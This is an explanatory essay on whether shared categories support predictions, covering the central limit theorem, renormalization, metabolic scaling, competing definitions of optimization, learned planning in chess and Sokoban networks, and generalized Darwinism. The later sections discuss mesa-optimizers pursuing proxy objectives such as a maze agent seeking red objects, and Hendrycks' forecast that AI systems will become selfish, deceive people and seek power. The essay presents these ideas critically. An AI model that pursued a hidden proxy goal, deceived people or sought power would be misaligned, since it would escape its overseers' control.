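The bell curve, or normal distribution, turns up in many unrelated subjects for a similar reason. By the central limit theorem, as you add up more independent random quantities from the same distribution, their total follows a bell curve more and more closely, almost regardless of that distribution.

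*Analogies in theoretical physics* (2010) derives the central limit theorem with a small renormalization group. Take a random quantity with an average of zero. Draw two independent values, add them and divide by √2. Then combine two of those results in the same way, and so on. Adding two independent values doubles the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and dividing by √2 halves it, so the variance never changes. Every other feature of the shape shrinks. Each round multiplies the skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, by 1/√2 and halves the usual measure of how heavy the tails are. After ten rounds, which combine 1,024 of the original values, the skewness and the tail measure have fallen to 1/32 and 1/1,024 of their original values. The distribution approaches the bell curve, the only one with that variance that the procedure leaves unchanged.

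The central limit theorem fails if the variance is infinite. Suppose you stand a meter from an endless straight wall, spin a pointer, and mark the spot on the wall where it points. Most marks are near you, but a few are extremely far away, when the pointer is almost parallel to the wall. Averaging a thousand marks doesn't help you locate the point nearest you, because the average is exactly as scattered as a single mark. *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem* (Amir, 2019) shows that, with a different rescaling, such sums can converge to other shapes, the Lévy stable distributions. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues, 2010) shows that each of these shapes is a fixed point with its own set of starting distributions that lead to it.

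Finite variance is hard to check from measurements alone, because any finite set of measurements has a finite variance. To be confident that the condition holds, you need to know something about the source. Human height has a finite variance because there is a limit to how tall people can grow. For earthquakes or financial crashes, you may not be able to infer much about the largest possible loss from the largest one so far.

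Independence also matters. Near a critical point, even distant arrows are correlated, so the ordinary theorem no longer describes their total. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems* (2018) explains that physicists then have to group the variables differently and use a different limit theorem.

### Can a category with varied members support laws?

Philosophers had been arguing about laws of this kind without relying on the physics. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be one particular state of the brain, since an octopus may feel pain with a nervous system very unlike ours. Jerry Fodor extended the idea to the sciences in *Special Sciences* (1974). His example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Coins, banknotes and checks can all be money, and no useful physical description covers exactly those things. Fodor concluded that economics and psychology can have genuine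 laws about categories that have no counterpart in physics.

Kim used the example of jade to argue against this use of multiple realizability. If octopus pain and human pain are physically very different, "pain" is no more projectible than "jade", and if they are similar, pain is not really multiply realized.

Robert Batterman argued in *Multiple Realizability and Universality* (2000) that physics already contains a counterexample to Kim's argument. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) summarizes his view as holding that universality is multiple realizability in physics, and that we explain it by finding reasons to ignore the microscopic details. This answers the part of Kim's argument that seemed hardest to escape, because a physicist who has measured the critical exponent β only in fluids can predict it for a uniaxial magnet, and the renormalization group explains why that prediction is legitimate.

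Kim can still say that pain is like jade, because nobody has shown which details of a nervous system make no difference to pain. Batterman's example establishes that a varied category can be projectible when someone has shown which details don't matter. *Idealizations and analogies* (2021) notes that Batterman keeps returning to critical phenomena, his paradigm case, even when discussing much simpler cases such as a buckling strut or a pendulum. His general account of explanation depends heavily on one very well understood example.

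Universality does not necessarily give higher-level sciences the independence from physics that Fodor hoped for. *Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014) accepts that universality is multiple realizability but argues that this is compatible with reduction, since physicists derive the critical exponents from theories of the parts. *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014) adds that physicists had partly explained the shared exponents before the renormalization group existed.

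Batterman and Collin Rice extended the argument to biology in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). They asked how a drastically simplified model can explain a real system that it hardly resembles. One of their examples is Ronald Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. If males are scarce, a son will on average have more offspring than a daughter, so parents who tend to have sons end up with more grandchildren, and the shortage disappears. Batterman and Rice argued that the model explains real populations because both belong to one universality class, and that one must show not only which features they share but also why the other features don't matter. Fisher's model applies only under certain conditions. In some wasps, for example, brothers compete with each other for mates, and mothers produce mostly daughters.

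Marc Lange raised two objections in 2015 that I find hard to answer. If Fisher's model explained a real population because both belong to the same class, the population would explain the model equally well, and nobody believes that. Belonging to the same class also looks like a feature that the model and the population share, so Batterman and Rice's account may turn into the shared-features account they reject. Neither objection affects prediction, which needs only that the class is real and that the new case belongs to it.

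Alexander Franklin's criticism, in *On the Renormalization Group Explanation of Universality* (2018), is more important for prediction. Building on work by Paul Mainwood, he argued that the procedure with blocks of arrows doesn't explain universality, because it follows one system at a time and gives no general reason why a different system should reach the same fixed point. Wilson's version gives one. It starts from a formula that contains every interaction compatible with a given dimension and symmetry, and shows that all but a few of them shrink. This result covers materials nobody has examined, because the formula already includes the interactions of any material with that dimension and symmetry.

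Anyone who groups evolution with gradient descent needs something like Wilson's version. Simulating several processes and finding that they behave alike would be like following one magnet at a time. To predict what a new training method will produce, they would have to describe all the processes the category allows and show that the differences between them, such as whether they use genes or gradients, don't affect the outcome in question.

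### Metabolic rate and body mass

Biologists have looked for laws of the same kind, and metabolic rate is the most famous attempt. An animal's metabolic rate B is the energy it uses per day at rest, and it rises with body mass M roughly as

B ∝ M^b

In 1883 Max Rubner used dogs to test an older idea that b, the exponent relating energy use to body mass, should be 2/3. Animals lose heat through their skin, and the surface of a body grows as the 2/3 power of its volume. In 1932 Max Kleiber found that 3/4 fitted mammals better. An animal 10,000 times heavier would use about 460 times as much energy if b is 2/3, and 1,000 times as much if it is 3/4. Other quantities seem to follow related powers. *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory* lists heart rates, which fall as M^(−1/4), and lifespans, which rise roughly as M^(1/4).

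In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed an explanation based on the body's network of blood vessels. They assumed that the network branches until it reaches every part of the body, that the smallest vessels are the same size in every species, and that evolution has kept the energy needed for pumping close to its minimum.

Suppose each vessel splits into n smaller ones. The next level toward the heart then has 1/n as many vessels. Each has n times the cross-section, because that wastes the least energy in large vessels, and is n^(1/3) times as long, because it serves n times the volume of tissue. Each level therefore holds n^(1/3) times as much blood as the one after it. If the body has N of the smallest vessels, its total blood volume is proportional to N^(4/3). Blood volume is also proportional to body mass M, and metabolic rate B is proportional to N, since each of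 the smallest vessels delivers the same amount. So B is proportional to M^(3/4).

If the derivation is right, it applies to a mouse and a whale for the same reason, and the 4 in the exponent comes from the three dimensions of space plus one. Critics disputed both the mathematics and the biology. *Ecology's Big, Hot Idea* reports that Jan Kozłowski and Marek Konarzewski thought the equations could not produce a 3/4 power if the smallest vessels were the same size in every animal, and that large animals built this way would have more blood than their bodies could hold. Kozłowski also pointed out that animals of the same size can differ more than tenfold in metabolic rate.

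The data don't consistently support an exponent of 3/4 either. *Mass, phylogeny, and temperature are sufficient to explain differences in metabolic scaling* lists studies that support 2/3, others that support 3/4, and others in which the exponent depends on physiology, environment and the group of animals. In 2016, *Dinosaur Metabolism and the Allometry of Maximum Growth Rate* concluded that most recent studies had found no universal exponent. *Metabolic scaling* attributes some of the disagreement to the difficulty of measuring a standard metabolic rate reliably, especially in cold-blooded animals.

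Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Curvature in Metabolic Scaling* (2010). When they plotted metabolic rate against mass for mammals on logarithmic scales, where a power law makes a straight line, the data curved upward. The exponent is larger among big mammals than among small ones, so the slope of a fitted straight line depends on which sizes dominate the sample.

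The network model can produce a curve, but it bends in the opposite direction from the data. Friction matters more in narrow vessels, where the design that uses the least energy gives every level about the same amount of blood. Blood volume is then almost proportional to N, so the exponent is close to 1. Narrow vessels make up more of a small animal's network, so the model implies a larger exponent for small mammals than for large ones. Kolokotrones and colleagues suggested changes that would make the model fit.

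Changing a magnet's crystal or the strength of its forces moves the critical temperature but does not change β. In the network model, changing how the vessels narrow does change the exponent. Knowing that an animal has a branching blood supply is therefore not enough to predict its metabolic rate. A biologist would first have to examine the vessels.

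## What counts as optimization

Predicting what an optimizer will do requires knowing what to examine, which depends on how "optimizer" is defined. Under one definition AI researchers use, a ball rolling into a valley is part of an optimizing system, while under another, most neural networks are not optimizers.

### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky turned his idea of hitting small targets into a number in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). You need a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from worst to best. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened, and divide by the total to get a fraction p. The optimization power in bits is

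−log₂ p

If only 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the actual one, the process scores 10 bits. A process that produces the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, since two of the eight are at least as good. Each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one.

Suppose a ball rolls into a valley 1,024 meters wide and stops in the lowest meter. If we count each meter as one outcome and rank low ground above high ground, the ball scores 10 bits. If we count only two outcomes, "at the bottom" and "somewhere else", it scores 1 bit. If we weight each meter by how often balls come to rest there, it scores almost nothing, because nearly every ball ends up at the bottom. If we rank high ground above low ground, the ball has reached the worst outcome and scores zero however we count.

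One response is to weight each outcome by how likely it would be if nobody acted. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) defines the measure this way, but a commenter on the post objected that finding those default probabilities is the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so it should score more bits in the desert, but someone still has to work out how many. Utilities, which also record how much better one outcome is than another, could replace the ranking, but they have no natural unit. The choice of unit therefore shouldn't affect the score, yet under one proposal the post discusses, multiplying all utilities by ten multiplies the bits by ten.

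The ranking can also be invented after the fact. If a coin is tossed 30 times, there are about a billion possible sequences, so a mind that wanted exactly the one that came up would have exerted 30 bits of optimization power. Hanson raised the problem that any behavior maximizes some score in a comment on Yudkowsky's earlier post *Optimization* (2008). Yudkowsky answered that talk of preferences must make the total description of what we observe shorter. Stating the coin's supposed goal takes 30 bits, as many as writing down the sequence, so the description gets no shorter. The goal of the chess computer Deep Blue is worth stating because predicting that it will win is much easier than predicting its moves.

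That rule deals with the coin, but it makes optimization depend partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that a powerful enough mind might predict people as we predict the moving parts of a machine, without needing to mention their goals.

### Returning after a disturbance

The AI researcher Daniel Filan looked for a definition of an optimizer that a programmer could check by reading the code alone. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018) he argued against the idea that a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. A bottle cap keeps far more water in the bottle than there would be without it, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed. His liver was a harder case, because without it he could not work and his bank balance would be lower, yet it seems absurd to say that his liver optimizes his bank balance.

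The comparison also fails in the other direction, as Filan argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a guard keeps a gate shut, and a second guard would have taken over if the first had left. The gate would have stayed shut without the first guard, even though the first guard was trying to keep it shut.

Alex Flint proposed a different test in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Under this test, a system is optimizing if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points, which he calls the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. His first example is a program that guesses the square root of 2 and improves the guess by gradient descent. If you overwrite the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or print a wrong answer if you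 changed their data mid-run.

The ball in the valley passes this test. The bottle cap fails because, although water already inside the bottle stays there, a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. Billiard balls fail too, because moving one while they are rolling changes where they all stop. Flint thinks the question about the liver has no answer. The person and the economy together tend toward a higher bank balance, but asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

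Flint's test counts a lot of things as optimization. A hot cup of tea, for example, cools to room temperature from any starting temperature, and does so again if you reheat it. *Defining optimization* calls cases like this "boring optimization". Flint replies that optimization comes in degrees. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom, but if we add a robot whose task is to keep it there, the ball will get there even if someone builds a barrier in its path. The robot also adds a weakness, since a tiny change to its memory could make it carry the ball to the top. Flint calls this property retargetability, and a ball without a robot mostly lacks it.

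### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argued that the word "optimization" covers two kinds of process. Selection means trying candidates, learning how good each one is and keeping the best. Only the final choice matters, so a bad candidate wastes only the time spent on it. Control means acting once, in a situation where every step changes what is possible next. For example, a heat-seeking missile has only one flight, so it can't try several routes and keep the best.

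The distinction between selection and control affects how easily we can measure optimization in bits. A selection process has an explicit list of candidates and an explicit score, so we can compare its choice with a random one. A controller takes only one path, so to measure how small a target it hit, we have to imagine the other paths, decide which are typical and often guess what it was aiming at. Demski classed thermostats, plants and guided missiles as controllers. Chess programs belong in both groups, because they control a game by searching through possible moves before each turn.

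Demski couldn't find an exact boundary between selection and control. He considered defining selection as a process whose intermediate results don't matter, but the intermediate results of natural selection, his clearest case of selection in nature, are living animals. He finally suggested that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system, with some systems better suited to one than the other.

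### Optimizers that search internally

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the narrowest definition. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches through options, such as plans or actions, for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. What the system achieves is irrelevant. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, and the network that gradient descent produces usually isn't either, though it could be if it ran its own search.

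"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a trained network that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and calls the training process that produced it the base optimizer. Each has its own objective. Suppose an AI system is trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. The base objective is reaching doors, but during training a system that looked for red things would score just as well as one that looked for doors. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the trained system may go skillfully to the furniture.

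Hubinger and colleagues distinguished the objective inside a system from its "behavioral objective", which an observer would infer from its actions. Even a brick has a behavioral objective, since it perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a brick. Their own definition of an optimizer avoids that problem but is difficult to apply. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, they concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that researchers' limited ability to interpret neural networks makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one.

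The four notions sort the same six things quite differently:

| Case | Bits of optimization power | Tends to a small target despite disturbance | Selection or control | Searches internally on an explicit objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Zero to many, depending on the counting and ranking | Yes | Neither | No |
| Bottle cap | Some, if we rank "water inside" highest | No | Neither | No |
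| Thermostat | A few, if we rank comfortable temperatures highest | Yes, together with the heater and the room | Control | No; it may store a target but compares no options |
| Liver | Some, even for the owner's bank balance | No answer for the liver alone | Control, of blood chemistry | No |
| Natural selection | Many, if we rank by reproductive success | Only if populations return to the same traits | Selection | Doubtful; nothing stores the objective |
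| Trained network | Depends on the task and the ranking | Not a face classifier; perhaps a network that steers a robot | Control, possibly with selection inside | Only if someone finds a search inside |

Natural selection is a less clear example of optimization than the usual comparison with AI training suggests. One gene variant can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. Yudkowsky said such a cycle is not optimization, because the population isn't moving up any consistent ranking.

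### The no-free-lunch theorems

"Search method" is a wider category than most of these. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if we count only how many different candidates they try.

Suppose each of three boxes holds either a prize or nothing, so there are eight possible arrangements, and you may open two boxes. One player always opens the left box and then the middle one. Another opens the middle box first and uses what is inside to choose the next one. Both find at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements, as does anyone who opens two different boxes. This is because the contents of one box tell you nothing about the others if all eight arrangements count equally.

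The theorem covers evolution, gradient descent and human planning. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, cited it in a 2017 essay as proof that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

But if every arrangement counts equally, nearly all of the problems are noise. With 1,000 boxes there are 2^1000 arrangements, and fewer than one in 1,000 has a description more than ten binary digits shorter than a list of what is in each box. Real problems are much more regular. If an engineer moves a planned road by a meter, the cost usually changes only a little, so one estimate helps predict the next. Later mathematicians showed that the theorem holds only if every reshuffling of a problem's values among the candidates is equally likely, and nobody expects that of road costs or English sentences. A method that uses such regularities can beat random guessing on every problem that people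 care about and do worse only on noise.

The new case therefore does not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem does show that when a search method succeeds, the problem is part of the reason, so a claim about how well AI systems will do has to include something about the problems they will face.

### Do trained networks search?

Chess is a good place to test whether a network searches internally, because people know what searching for a move involves. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network alone chooses a move in a single pass of calculation, and it still played at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

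"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 chess puzzles and keeps 22,500 that a strong network solved and a weaker version didn't. For each one, it makes a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that alters the strong network's choice of move but hardly affects the weak one's. It then runs the strong network on the original puzzle, replacing the internal values for one square with those from the altered board. If the network's choice changes, those values influenced it.

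The network's choice of move depended heavily on the square the player should move to after the opponent's reply. Replacing the network's internal values for that square in the tenth of 15 layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The same change at the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered them by 0.55. Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carried information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the strength of that connection to zero, one number out of about 1.5 million, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple program trained to read the network's internal values could name the best later move with 92% accuracy.

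This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves, but weaker evidence that it searches. The experimenters chose puzzles that seemed to need look-ahead, and claimed to find it only in some positions. A network might also represent one good continuation without comparing it with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the analysis to longer sequences and to alternative moves, which bear more directly on whether the network compares options.

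*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) explains that another Leela network learned to imitate the recorded results of an external search program. A network trained that way could play as if it searched because it had learned from the results of millions of searches. The network that imitated the search program is also strong without it, and won all five games against a human player rated above 2100, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

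A network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, does something closer to search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this network, which learned by trial and error, without a search program or a model of the rules to plan with. Part of its memory records the direction in which each box will be pushed from each position. These directions form paths, which the network extends forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path develop.

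*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that a Sokoban network developed plans over successive rounds of internal calculation. Very preliminary results for a network that plays Mini PacMan were less clear, and that network didn't seem to plan a fixed distance ahead.

Building paths and dropping blocked ones is a large part of what people mean by search. Taufeeque and colleagues called the procedure "planning-like". To count as a mesa-optimizer, the network would also need an explicit objective for scoring the alternatives, and a blocked path is easier to detect than a poor one.

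Researchers have mostly studied planning in language models through rhyme. A model writing the second line of a couplet might settle on the last word early (forward planning) and choose the words before it to fit (backward planning). *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Shifting a model's internal values toward a different rhyme (steering) affected both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

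*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reached a more limited conclusion about the Qwen-3 models. Steering changed the rhyme in the larger models (8 to 14 billion parameters). The experimenters then kept the words a model wrote under steering, turned the steering off and let the model finish the line. The models returned to the original rhyme almost 60% of the time, so those words had done little to prepare the new one. That percentage is somewhat inflated, because the test used only couplets that the models had rhymed successfully.

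Reading a plan out of a network is easier than showing that the network uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested the two separately and found that a model can contain clear information about an upcoming word without any identifiable place where that information determines the output. Even when a rhyme does guide the words before it, the model can be aiming at one word chosen in advance without comparing several.

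### Which predictions each notion supports

If we decide how to rank and count outcomes before we look at the results, a high score in bits is evidence that something other than chance produced them. If the process and its aims stay the same, its next result will probably rank high too. That is enough to predict that Deep Blue will win, but it doesn't help with a system whose aims are unknown or might change.

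Flint's notion passes all four checks for recovery from disturbance, provided we can identify the basin without testing every point in it. If we survey a valley and find that it slopes down to a single low point, we can predict where a ball will stop even from places where nobody has released one. Similarly, if an error function is shaped like a smooth bowl, gradient descent with small enough steps will reach the bottom from any start. The error functions of large neural networks aren't shaped like that, so this prediction doesn't extend to their training. Neither prediction covers a new kind of disturbance, such as turning the ball into a cube.

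Demski's category of selection supports a numerical prediction. If you draw 1,023 candidates at random and keep the best, it will on average be in the top 1/1,024 of the whole pool, which is about 10 bits of optimization. Getting another 10 bits takes about a thousand times as many candidates. This holds for seeds, job applicants and computer programs, but the prediction can be a poor guide if the draws are not random. Natural selection and gradient descent both build on earlier results, so the formula applies to neither as a whole. The formula also doesn't predict what the chosen candidate will do afterwards.

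Internal search is the only one of the four notions that bears directly on behavior in new situations. If the network in the maze compares routes by whether they lead to something red, we can predict that it will walk past a blue door. But we first have to find both the search and its objective, since we can know that a system searches without knowing what it is searching for. So far, the best candidates for internal search are systems that play board games and Sokoban. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

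Knowing that gradient descent produced a network establishes neither condition, since gradient descent also produces image classifiers, which in general don't search for anything.

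## Natural selection outside biology

Researchers disagree about what counts as an optimizer, but natural selection has a standard definition, and it doesn't mention genes. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behavior.
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
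3. Offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.

While all three conditions hold, the population will evolve. The moths on dark bark meet them, and programs, recipes or companies could too. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the phrase "universal Darwinism" in 1983 to argue that life on other planets would also evolve by selection. Writers now use it for the broader claim that the theory covers any population that meets the conditions, living or not.

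In 1980 the philosopher David Hull distinguished two roles in such a population. A replicator passes its structure on to copies. An interactor deals with its environment "as a cohesive whole", and what happens to it determines which replicators make more copies (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Units and Levels of Selection*). In the moths, the genes are the replicators, and the insect that a bird eats or overlooks is the interactor.

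For an AI product, the obvious replicator is the file of parameters, which a computer can copy exactly. The interactor is what the customer uses, including the written instructions, interface, price and brand. If the product sells because it is cheap, the model inside it spreads whatever its other traits. The next version may inherit only the training data or the general design. Anyone who claims that selection will spread a trait among AI systems therefore has to explain which replicator carries it.

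### The Price equation

George Price, an American who took up genetics in London, published an equation in 1970 that splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's trait, w is the number of descendants it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if individuals with a higher z tend to leave more descendants. Δz is the difference between an individual's trait and the average trait of its descendants, and E is the average over all individuals. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of transmission.

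Suppose half of a population has trait 0 and half has trait 1. Individuals with trait 0 leave one descendant each, and individuals with trait 1 leave three. The average trait is 0.50 and the average number of descendants is 2. The covariance between trait and number of descendants is the average of their product, 1.5, minus the product of their averages, 1, which is 0.5. Dividing by the average number of descendants gives 0.25. If all descendants have their parent's trait, the transmission term is zero, so the average trait rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Counting gives the same result, since three of every four descendants have trait 1.

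Now suppose that one in three descendants of the trait-1 individuals reverts to trait 0. Selection still adds 0.25 to the average, but transmission subtracts 0.25, so the average stays at 0.50. Lewontin's three conditions all hold, since the individuals differ, the difference affects how many descendants they leave, and offspring still resemble their parents more than they resemble the others. According to *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin said in 1985 that these conditions were sufficient as well as necessary. This case contradicts that claim if "evolution" means a change in the average. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, offered two new formulations, each suited to a different use of the conditions.

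Price's equation is an identity, true by arithmetic for any change in which you can trace the later items back to the earlier ones. If half of a teacher's worksheets are stamped, and she makes three copies of each stamped sheet and one of each plain sheet, the share of stamped sheets rises to 75%. The equation holds whether she chose them deliberately or by accident. If she makes more copies of the plain ones next week, the covariance between being stamped and the number of copies turns negative, and the equation still holds.

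To forecast anything, you have to add an assumption that could be false, such as that the two kinds will keep leaving one and three descendants respectively. The average would then reach 0.90 in the next generation. The equation is general enough for the biologist Steven Frank to use it in a general law of learning. For the same reason, its applying to AI systems is no evidence about which traits they will have.

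### What complex adaptation needs

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, and many populations that meet them never produce anything as complex as an eye. Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, explained why in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. He placed populations in a space with several dimensions. Populations in one region, which he calls paradigmatic, can build up complex adaptations. Others are marginal or meet only the minimal conditions.

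One dimension is how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits. Suppose a design needs a thousand parts, and each copy gets each part right 99% of the time. Only about one copy in 23,000 would get every part right, so the population would lose improvements as fast as it gained them. At 99.99% per part, about 90% of copies would be intact. Copying can also be too accurate. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that most computer viruses spread without mutating, so selection has no new variants to act on.

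Another dimension is how much variation there is. A third is the shape of the fitness landscape, an imaginary map on which each point is a possible design and its height is the number of descendants that design leaves. On a smooth landscape, a small change in design makes a small difference to success, so a population can climb step by step. On a rugged one, almost any change to a working design ruins it. Success must also depend on the individuals' own traits. If lightning kills half a flock at random, the survivors become the parents of the next generation, but they are no better adapted than the birds that died.

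Antibody-making cells evolve in a way that is close to the paradigm case of natural selection, even though it happens inside one body. During an infection, some of these cells start to divide, and their antibody genes mutate about a million times faster than their other genes. Cells whose antibodies bind the germ more tightly get more of the chemical signals that trigger division, and most of the others die. Within weeks, this process produces antibodies that bind far more tightly than the first ones did, without anyone designing them.

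| | Antibody cells | Business routines | Released AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful heredity | High, apart from the fast-mutating antibody genes | Low unless a firm works at it; new staff relearn a routine and change it | Perfect for a copied file, much lower when developers train a successor from the beginning |
| Abundant variation | Very large numbers of cells, with random mutations | Few firms, with changes that managers plan | Few leading models, but many altered versions of those that anyone may download |
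| Smooth landscape | Fairly; most small changes in shape alter the grip a little | Uneven; a routine often works only alongside others | Uneven; a slight adjustment to the parameters usually does little, but a new training method can do a lot |
| Success from own traits | Mostly | Partly; location, credit and luck matter | Partly; price, brand and default settings matter |

Business routines can change position in this space. Intel, the chipmaker, had a policy called "Copy Exactly" of reproducing a working factory at a new site down to small details. Its methods were therefore copied more faithfully than a restaurant owner can copy the place across the street.

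Boudry and Friederich add two dimensions on which AI models are far from paradigm cases of natural selection. AI developers borrow from rivals as well as from their own earlier models, so lines of descent merge. Engineers also plan their changes and often make large ones, whereas mutation is blind and usually small. The success of AI products can therefore owe as much to the engineers' understanding as to selection. Knowing that AI models meet Lewontin's conditions is not enough to tell how much of a model's design selection explains.

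### The dispute in economics

Economists argued about applying natural selection outside biology before AI researchers did. In 1982 Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter treated firms' routines as something like genes. Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen later put this in Hull's terms, with habits and routines as replicators and firms as interactors. Critics objected that firms are unlike organisms because managers plan ahead, companies merge, and people pass on what they learn.

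*In Defence of Generalized Darwinism* (2008), by Howard Aldrich, Hodgson, Hull, Knudsen and two colleagues, replies that critics of this kind mistake a generalization for an analogy. It argues that firms and animals both belong to a class of systems in which variation, inheritance and selection operate, though the details differ. Planning is not an objection, because Lewontin's conditions don't require blind variation. Acquired habits aren't one either, because the conditions don't specify how offspring come to resemble their parents.

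That answer deals with the objection about resemblance, but it leaves open what the generalization implies. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that the general principles don't explain any particular case without further facts about it. A critic can object that if those facts about routines, contracts and credit fully explain the case, an economist could leave out the general principles without losing any of the explanation.

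In 2011, the historians of biology Georgy Levit and Uwe Hossfeld and the economist Ulrich Witt made a different objection, arguing that biologists don't use the three principles to explain evolution in nature. On this view, an economist who borrows the principles gets a summary of Darwinism without the theory that made it successful, such as an account of how inheritance works. Witt prefers to start from the dispositions that biological evolution gave people and study how culture developed from there. Guido Buenstorf had doubted in 2006 that the framework was much use for studying competition between firms. A new company often gets its know-how from its founder's former employer and goes on changing while it competes. That know-how can be called a "replicator", but the label doesn't help anyone predict which new companies will survive.

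Generalized Darwinism has one clear use in economics: economists can use Price's equation to separate the effects of competition and learning on productivity. Suppose two bakeries have the same number of workers and produce 10 and 20 loaves per worker each hour, so the average is 15. A year later the second bakery has three times as many workers as the first, and both have improved by 2 loaves. The average is now 19.5. Of the rise of 4.5, 2.5 came from the growth of the better bakery and 2 from improvement inside the bakeries. This split only describes a change that has already happened, so the critics are right that it doesn't explain why the second bakery grew. Aldrich and colleagues are also right that using it doesn't require treating bakeries as animals.

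This dispute is about the theory, because both sides could agree on every fact about an industry and still disagree about whether the shared category explains any of them. (Whether competition justifies treating firms as if they maximized profit is a further claim, which needs more than the three conditions.)

### Will competition make AI selfish?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, drew a forecast from Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, argued from three premises:

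1. AI systems vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others, so natural selection acts on them.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. The exceptions depend on conditions, such as kinship or the exchange of favors, that are unlikely to make AI systems altruistic toward people.
3. Competition between companies and between countries will be strong enough for selection to outweigh developers' efforts to make AI safe.

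He concluded that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He also thought AI systems would evolve quickly, because they could pass through many generations in the time people take to raise one.

Boudry and Friederich accept the first premise. A new system counts as resembling an old one if developers modify the old one, train on similar data or copy its design. But the premise is so easy to satisfy that it is not very informative. In an appendix, Hendrycks shows that legal systems, musical genres and car designs also meet the three conditions for natural selection, and none of them threatens to replace humanity. He explains the difference by noting that AI systems can be agents, while car designs are not. If he is right, the danger must come from something about agents as well as from selection.

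The second premise depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks applies the word to behavior that spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it is intended. Lions that kill the cubs of rival males are selfish in this sense, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. So is an AI system that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless. Such a wide definition makes it almost automatically true that the systems that spread will be selfish, so the claim does badly on the first of the four checks. Hendrycks also claims, more alarmingly, that these systems will deceive people and seek power. That doesn't follow from the wide definition, and he notes that selfishness need not include seeking power or even self-preservation. A worker bee that dies defending the hive is still selfish by this definition, because it helps to spread the genes it shares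 with its relatives.

Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about cocker spaniels. Someone could describe the genes for floppy ears as manipulating breeders into making more copies of them. This description is not strictly wrong, but it doesn't help predict whether the dog will bite.

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The first premise is true of any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including breeding, but the evidence for the second comes mostly from animals whose reproduction nobody controls. Breeders choose which dogs have puppies, and for many breeds they have chosen meek and obedient ones. A dog that attacks people often leaves no descendants because its owner has it put down. Boudry and Friederich call AI development domestication because people likewise decide which systems to build, release and discard. They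 think domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since breeders also made fighting dogs and armies may want the most lethal AI they can get.

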